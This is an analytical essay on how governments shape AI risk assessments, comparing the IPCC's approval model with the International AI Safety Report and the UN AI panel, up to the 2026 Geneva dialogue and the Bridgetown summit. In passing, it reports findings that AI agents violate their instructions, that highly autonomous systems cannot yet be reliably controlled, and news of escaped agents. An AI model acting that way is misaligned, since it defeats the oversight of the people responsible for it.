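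The panel also relies on the 2026 International AI Safety Report for several points, including the dilemma that evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to act on it. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and Balaraman Ravindran, who had been India's nominee to the Safety Report's panel. The UN panel's agreement with the report is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

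### Where governments act before publication

| Stage | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree each outline | Governments requested the report; the chair decides the scope | Governments set limits by resolution; the panel chooses topics within them |
| People | Governments elect the Bureau and nominate authors | Governments nominate advisers; the chair appoints writers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
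| Drafts | Governments comment in writing | Nominees comment | Governments have no formal role |
| Money and staff | Governments agree the budget, and some host support units | Britain provides the secretariat, with staff from Bengio's institute | UN staff support the panel, and donors contribute |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary by consensus | The chair decides | Members decide by "broad consensus" |

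At the IPCC, governments can influence both these early stages and the approval session. For the AI assessments, the early stages are their only opportunity to influence the text before publication. A government that cares about a particular sentence therefore has to act before it knows the wording, unless its nominee sees the draft.

The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Safety Report's secretariat until they find a long-term international home for it. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects the advisers' comments and coordinates the edits that follow, so one government's employees may handle the comments of all the others. This gives them an opportunity for influence,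 but there is no evidence that they have used it to favour Britain. The French-hosted unit that assists the IPCC's Working Group I may have a similar opportunity, but other governments can challenge the summary afterwards.

The UN panel is funded partly by voluntary contributions. The July report acknowledges contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. Neither the US nor China is listed. The resolution requires the UN to make such contributions public. A donor could threaten to stop paying, but this would be a clumsy way to change one sentence, and the threat might become public.

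UN staff are more directly involved in the writing. Three people from the UN University helped with drafting and editing, and nine from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs. To protect the panel's independence, the drafting staff answer to the panel on substance and to the university only on administrative matters.

Governments may have the most influence over the panel through their power to renew it. The resolution lets the General Assembly decide during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The session begins a few months after the next annual report and well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The members therefore know that governments could end or change the panel soon after reading that report.

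### Whether experts soften text in advance

De Pryck found that IPCC authors sometimes censor themselves because they expect governments to object. Others keep the text and prepare to defend it, as one chapter's authors did in 2013.

Nobody involved in either AI assessment appears to have publicly described softening a finding to please a government. Ressa's comment about caution comes closest, but she was talking about scientific agreement. Readers of a finished report can't tell from an omission alone whether the panel was being careful about a finding that half its members doubted, or softened the text to avoid a government's objection to a finding they all believed.

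Governments' sensitivities did affect some details of the July report, but these don't change its findings about AI. A map of how well AI serves different languages has notes on the status of Kashmir, the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and the dispute over the Falkland Islands. According to the report's disclaimer, its place names imply no UN opinion on any territory.

Much of the report lacks this caution. It names the US and China as the countries where computing power is concentrated, warns of "authoritarian capture", and describes growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions. Members determined to avoid offending Washington or Beijing would probably have cut some of this. However, the finished text cannot show what the members considered and left out.

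The reasons for softening the text also differ. A vaguer draft may save IPCC authors a fight in the approval session. The AI experts face no such session, so they should have less incentive to soften their text in advance, although the UN panel's members still have to consider the renewal decision. Bengio has to seek consensus among the government nominees before he can overrule them, and he needs their goodwill because the UK government expects them to promote the findings in their own countries. He could reasonably accept a milder phrase to keep a nominee's support. This is an inference from the rules, and nobody has reported it.

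A chair with the final say could also make the text stronger than most experts want. The right to a footnote gives some protection against this, but only to nominees who are willing to dissent openly.

The coverage of chemical and biological weapons shows how hard it is to explain a gap between two reports. The July report says that the risk from non-state actors remains poorly understood, which is a judgement about evidence. It leaves out military uses because governments excluded them from the mandate. The 2026 Safety Report, which has a separate section on biological and chemical risks, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Comparing the two reports can show that one treats a subject more cautiously, but the reason could be the panel's evidence, its mandate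 or its fear of objections.

Published drafts and review comments, like the IPCC's, would be better evidence, but neither the 2024 rules nor the UN resolution requires the AI assessments to release them.

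## Whether government disputes disappear or move to a later stage

Governments with no say over a report's final wording can still dispute the report, quote only the parts that suit them, or ignore it. Whether excluding them is better than letting them negotiate the text depends largely on how bound they feel by findings they have approved.

### The case for approval

Pachauri argued that the IPCC's findings belong to governments because governments approved them. Christopher Field and Vicente Barros, who co-chaired the 2014 report on climate impacts, also defended the approval sessions in a 2015 *Science* article about the value they add.

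Approval makes later denials embarrassing. It also informs governments, since delegates who spend a week on a summary learn the evidence and may have to explain it to their ministers. During approval, delegates have to argue in front of the summary's authors, who can reject a false claim on the spot. Keeping governments out of the drafting could therefore move the dispute to later policy negotiations, where the authors have no such power and nobody is responsible for defending the science.

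*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) applies this argument to AI. The paper followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with Oxford researchers a year before the UN created its AI panel. It recommends that scientists and governments write the UN's reports together, as at the IPCC, and considers the process of reaching consensus valuable in itself because the officials involved would meet again in other negotiations. It also warns that a UN process run purely by scientists could dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to gain political legitimacy.

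### The case for independence

The argument for independence is that deleting a finding does more damage than ignoring it. No reader of the summary sees a sentence that governments delete before publication, whereas if one government ignores a published sentence, other governments, journalists and voters can still use it, and a later government can accept it.

Having independent authors write the assessment also leaves governments all the decisions they are entitled to make. A minister can accept that nobody can reliably control the most autonomous AI systems and still oppose regulation, because it would slow useful research or because rivals would ignore it. Governments can have that policy dispute after the evidence is published.

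Pouget and colleagues accept part of this. They write that involving officials slows the work and can dilute the findings, especially where scientists have to judge how likely future scenarios are. Much of what governments want to know about advanced AI depends on such judgements. They also admit that the IPCC model may be too ambitious, since bodies that copied it have had less success and the IPCC itself has become more politicised.

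If approving an IPCC summary gives governments a sense of ownership, they should rarely fight over it afterward. If the UN AI panel's independence only postpones the fight, governments should start disputing its findings once they have to act on them.

### "Welcome" or "note" at COP24

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming fits the ownership argument poorly. Governments requested the report in 2015 and approved its summary in October 2018, although the US stated that approval did not mean endorsement. At the COP24 climate summit in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it.

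The technical talks ended without an agreed text. Ministers later agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invite countries to use it, without saying whether they welcomed its findings.

Approval did not prevent this dispute, since all four objectors belonged to the body that had approved the summary two months earlier. But approval may have narrowed the dispute. The argument was over a verb rather than the truth of a particular finding, and a government that had approved the findings line by line would have struggled to call them false.

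The seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, which has no government-approved summary, offers a rough comparison. Its reception at the UN Environment Assembly was mixed, but not obviously worse than the reception of the IPCC's 1.5°C report at the Katowice climate summit. However, ministers welcomed the *Outlook*'s launch only in a declaration, which matters less than a climate summit decision, so governments had less reason to fight over it.

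China was not one of the four objectors at COP24, but this is weak evidence that it felt bound by the summary. China had an interest in appearing more committed to the Paris Agreement than the US, which had announced its withdrawal the year before. It could also leave the objecting to Saudi Arabia, as it may sometimes have done in IPCC sessions.

China's later behaviour is more informative. In March 2023, it tried to delete the 2035 emission figures from the IPCC's synthesis summary. That December, at the COP28 summit in Dubai, it joined the consensus on a decision that recognised the 60% figure for 2035. This supports the ownership argument, because a number China had resisted became hard to keep out of a political text nine months later.

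The same decision shows that governments can qualify a finding after approving it. The IPCC had found that global emissions peak before 2025 in the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C. The Dubai text repeats this but adds that it "does not imply peaking in all countries within this time frame". The addition is correct, since global emissions can fall while some countries' emissions still rise. It also suited China, which had promised that its emissions would peak before 2030, although the decision does not record who asked for it.

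Accepting a global figure also did not settle China's share of the cuts. In September 2025, Xi Jinping pledged to cut China's emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. This is compatible with a global cut of 60% only if other countries cut by much more than that. Approval seems to help a number get into later agreements, but it does much less to settle who has to act on it.

### What governments said in Geneva

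The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN AI panel's co-chairs presented its report, and ministers then gave short speeches. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day, shows several ways in which governments used the report:

| Speaker | Use of the panel's work | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | Welcomed the report and its "evidence-based approach" | Endorsement |
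| Spain | Praised the panel and cited it in support of regulation | Endorsement |
| Algeria | Took note of the report "with appreciation" | Acknowledgement |
| Group of 77 and China | Cited findings on concentration and inequality | Selective quotation |
| Saudi Arabia | Gave a figure that matches the panel's, without naming the panel | Selective quotation |
| China's industry minister | None | Silence |

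Lesotho "welcomed" the report and Algeria "took note" of it. A similar difference in wording divided governments at COP24, but it caused no trouble in Geneva because each government was speaking for itself and they didn't have to agree on shared wording.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said that the report confirmed many concerns these countries had raised throughout the process. It cited the panel's findings on the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and on the risk that AI will reinforce inequality. It did not mention the panel's finding that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking.

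Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power and of the intellectual property in AI, then offered Saudi Arabia as a partner in closing the gap. The panel's comparable figure covers only the 500 largest known clusters of AI computers and excludes intellectual property. In an IPCC session, an author could have corrected the claim before it went into an agreed text, but the panel's co-chairs had no such role in the ministers' debate.

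UN officials were selective too. António Guterres reduced the panel's seven fields to three warnings, about speed, power and truth. He mentioned that AI systems were making choices with less and less human oversight, but did not repeat the panel's blunter statement about control.

### China's silence

China's industry minister did not mention the panel in his speech. He called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, praised open-source models such as DeepSeek for lowering costs, and invited the delegates to a conference in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its ambassador Jia Guide said in Geneva that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides".

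Little can be inferred from this silence because it was common. In a sample of 13 national statements from the first day, only those by Spain, Lesotho and Algeria mentioned the panel or its report. Ministers from Poland, Kazakhstan, Portugal, Qatar, Costa Rica and the United Arab Emirates also left it out. Most of them used their few minutes to describe their own countries' programmes and priorities, as China's minister did.

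Chinese state media did not hide the findings either. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A week later, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentioned that the panel had presented a report in Geneva but gave none of its findings. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the panel's job as providing a factual baseline for all countries. The centre does not speak for the government, but its description hardly suggests an official campaign against the panel.

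China's policy dispute with the US over chips did come up in Geneva. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, through which China says it will support other countries. Zambia urged states to refrain from "unilateral economic measures" that breach international law and called for stable supply chains. The statement did not name the US or its export controls, or cite the panel's evidence on computing power.

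Both sides of the approval debate could cite this. The dispute over chips went ahead without anyone attacking the science, as defenders of independence would expect. But the science also played no visible part in the dispute, which is the neglect that defenders of approval worry about.

### Washington's objection to the forum

The clearest American statements about the UN's work on AI came before the panel's report. When the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, an American think tank. China supported a global framework and wanted all countries to take part. In February 2026, Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects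 global AI governance*, 2026). The US had voted against the panel's members eight days earlier.

These objections are to the UN having a role, not to the accuracy of the panel's findings. Letting governments approve the text would not obviously have removed them. It might have given the US a reason to take part, but it would also have given a government that disliked the whole exercise a way to stop it.

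The open criticism of the report's content came from outside government. The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) called the report worse than a disappointment. The campaign group thought the panel had gathered damning evidence of how capital was accumulating in the AI market and then retreated into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies". It found the conclusions too weak, whereas a government in an approval session would more often ask for weaker ones.

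### A summary that nobody had to approve

The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary records what the chairs heard, so governments did not have to agree on each sentence. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), quotes part of the summary. The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity. Another was that "persistent divides" in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

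The sentence on divides is consistent with the panel's findings but gives no percentages and names no country. Governments might have approved a similar sentence if they had negotiated the panel's own summary. The panel's percentages for the US and China remain publicly available in its report, but an approval session would have replaced them with the vague sentence.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists the summary's recurring themes as global divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. The list omits control of autonomous systems, the subject of one of the panel's most serious findings, though the summary may still mention it.

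Geneva is therefore a poor test of whether independence postpones disputes. Governments fought at COP24 because they had to adopt a common decision and agree on which verb it would use to respond to the IPCC report. In Geneva, each government could praise, use or ignore the report. They may not have fought because they accepted the findings, or only because nothing depended on the findings yet.

The meeting may still have provided some of the learning that approval sessions offer. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a debate on AI. A government that is new to the subject probably gains more from hearing the scientists than from negotiating their wording. But a government that listens to a presentation for a morning puts in much less effort than one that checks every line of a summary, and it has much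 less reason to defend the result.

### From the thematic briefs to Bridgetown

The panel published its second thematic brief on 22 November 2026. The September brief had covered the loss of control over AI agents, and this one covered how countries can build AI capacity without the most advanced models. They can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or train their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thought narrower systems and adapted open models could enable "sovereign AI" and let countries avoid many risks. It added that the most advanced models still needed effective guardrails before and during deployment.

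China's minister had praised open models for similar reasons in July, and its ambassador had spoken about digital sovereignty. There is no evidence that China influenced the brief, and many developing countries want the same things. The brief is convenient for China to quote, provided it leaves out the guardrails. Xinhua's article included them, although its headline was about the alternatives to frontier models.

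The day after the brief appeared, Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Scientists and politicians were therefore in close contact, but the summit had no authority over the panel's text.

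In the Bridgetown Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In an approved summary, this aim might have replaced the finding about present methods, but here the two could coexist.

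Accounts differ on what Guterres asked governments to do. Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him calling on them "to begin discussions" on one. He may have said both, but the second request is weaker because governments could satisfy it by meeting once.

Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the Call as a political appeal with no firm promises of money. Guterres hoped for initial pledges of about $3 billion to an AI fund, but the text names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and it was unclear which governments would formally join. As in Geneva, neither the US nor China had to refuse anything, because the hosts could issue their text without them.

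The panel's work did come up in the discussion. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and the panel stressed the value of testing in local languages in its brief. This use of the evidence was uncontroversial at a meeting held in the Caribbean.

The link to the September brief on loss of control is harder to establish. Guterres wanted independent checks on powerful models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an emergency switch. These demands fit the brief, but a summer of news about escaped agents could also have prompted them, so the brief may have had little to do with them.

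The Bridgetown proposals could lead to the dispute that did not happen in Geneva. If governments negotiate a framework with duties to test models and report incidents, they will have to agree on what goes wrong and how often. A government that wants lighter duties will then have a reason to dispute the panel's evidence, as governments dispute IPCC findings when money and emission cuts depend on them.

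### A council with footnotes

Several designs would give governments some say over an AI assessment without the IPCC's full consensus rule. The International AI Safety Report already uses a mild version, in which an adviser can record a dissent. Ireland's adviser did so in the 2024 interim edition, noting concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. This let readers see the objection without requiring changes to the rest of the text.

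Morse and colleagues at Oxford wanted to give this right to governments themselves, through the advisory council of 40 states that the General Assembly did not adopt. They compared a footnote to a reservation to a treaty, in which a state joins but exempts itself from one paragraph. The council would need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report as well as to change its wording, which gives some power to a large minority:

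| Governments on the council acting together | What they could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add a footnote of dissent |
| 14 | Deny the report the two-thirds it needs for approval |
| 27 | Rewrite a sentence, or approve the report |

Under the plan, the US and China could not block the report or change its wording on their own. If both objected to a sentence on control, they would need the support of 12 other governments to block the report and 25 to change the sentence.

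The arrangement would still let a bloc of 14 apply pressure. The bloc could not rewrite a sentence, but it could threaten to reject the report unless the others agreed to change the sentence. As a partial safeguard, the researchers proposed publishing each working group's findings as a preliminary draft before the council saw the annual report, so that readers could spot what governments had removed. It would still be awkward if the two countries with the most advanced AI companies footnoted the same warning, since they are best placed to act on it.

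### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments. Every few years, governments would help write a broad UN report that covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and an organization outside the UN's government-led process would host it. The paper suggests the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes as hosts, but finds drawbacks in each.

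Publishing an independent report alongside the UN summary would mainly limit the effects of disputes over scope. Many countries care more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, and a single report has limited space for both concerns. With two reports, a long argument about development funds would not delay a warning about a new model. The independent report could also keep a finding that governments had cut from the UN summary.

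Publishing a separate independent report would leave the approval dispute in place for the UN report, which would face the same pressure for vaguer wording as the IPCC. It would also give governments a new way to quote selectively. If scientists wrote that reliable control methods were lacking and the UN summary called them underdeveloped, a government could cite the UN summary as more legitimate. The Carnegie paper recommends shared advisers and joint events to keep the reports connected, but warns that connecting them too closely would slow the independent report.

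Governments ended up with a different pair from the one in the Carnegie plan. The International AI Safety Report resembles the plan's independent half, but experts also run the UN panel, the arrangement the paper warned against. The paper's warning about diluted content looks wrong so far, given how plainly the July report describes the problem of control. It is still unclear whether its warning about legitimacy was right. The Group of 77 and China treated the report as confirmation of their own concerns, and the US had opposed the panel from the start.

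### Separate talks for the most political questions

Governments can also take the hardest subject out of an assessment and deal with it elsewhere. They have done this with military AI, which the UN panel is not allowed to cover. Diplomats negotiate on autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva, which governments extended shortly before the Bridgetown summit, but only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung.

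Separating civilian from military AI stops a dispute over weapons from holding up findings about jobs, languages or children, but weapons still come up at the meetings. Guterres told the Geneva dialogue that its subject was civilian AI but that AI "does not respect that line", and then called for a ban on what he called killer robots. He repeated the call in Bridgetown, where military AI was also off the agenda.

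The main drawback is that the separate talks may have no shared evidence to work from. The UN panel can't assess how reliable autonomous weapons are, so negotiators have to rely on national experts and on what armed forces choose to disclose. The problem would be smaller for country comparisons, like the income groups that governments deleted from the 2014 climate summary, because independent researchers can publish the figures and negotiators can argue over what they mean. Weapons data are mostly secret, so when governments move a dispute about weapons out of a scientific assessment for political reasons, it can become harder to settle on the evidence.
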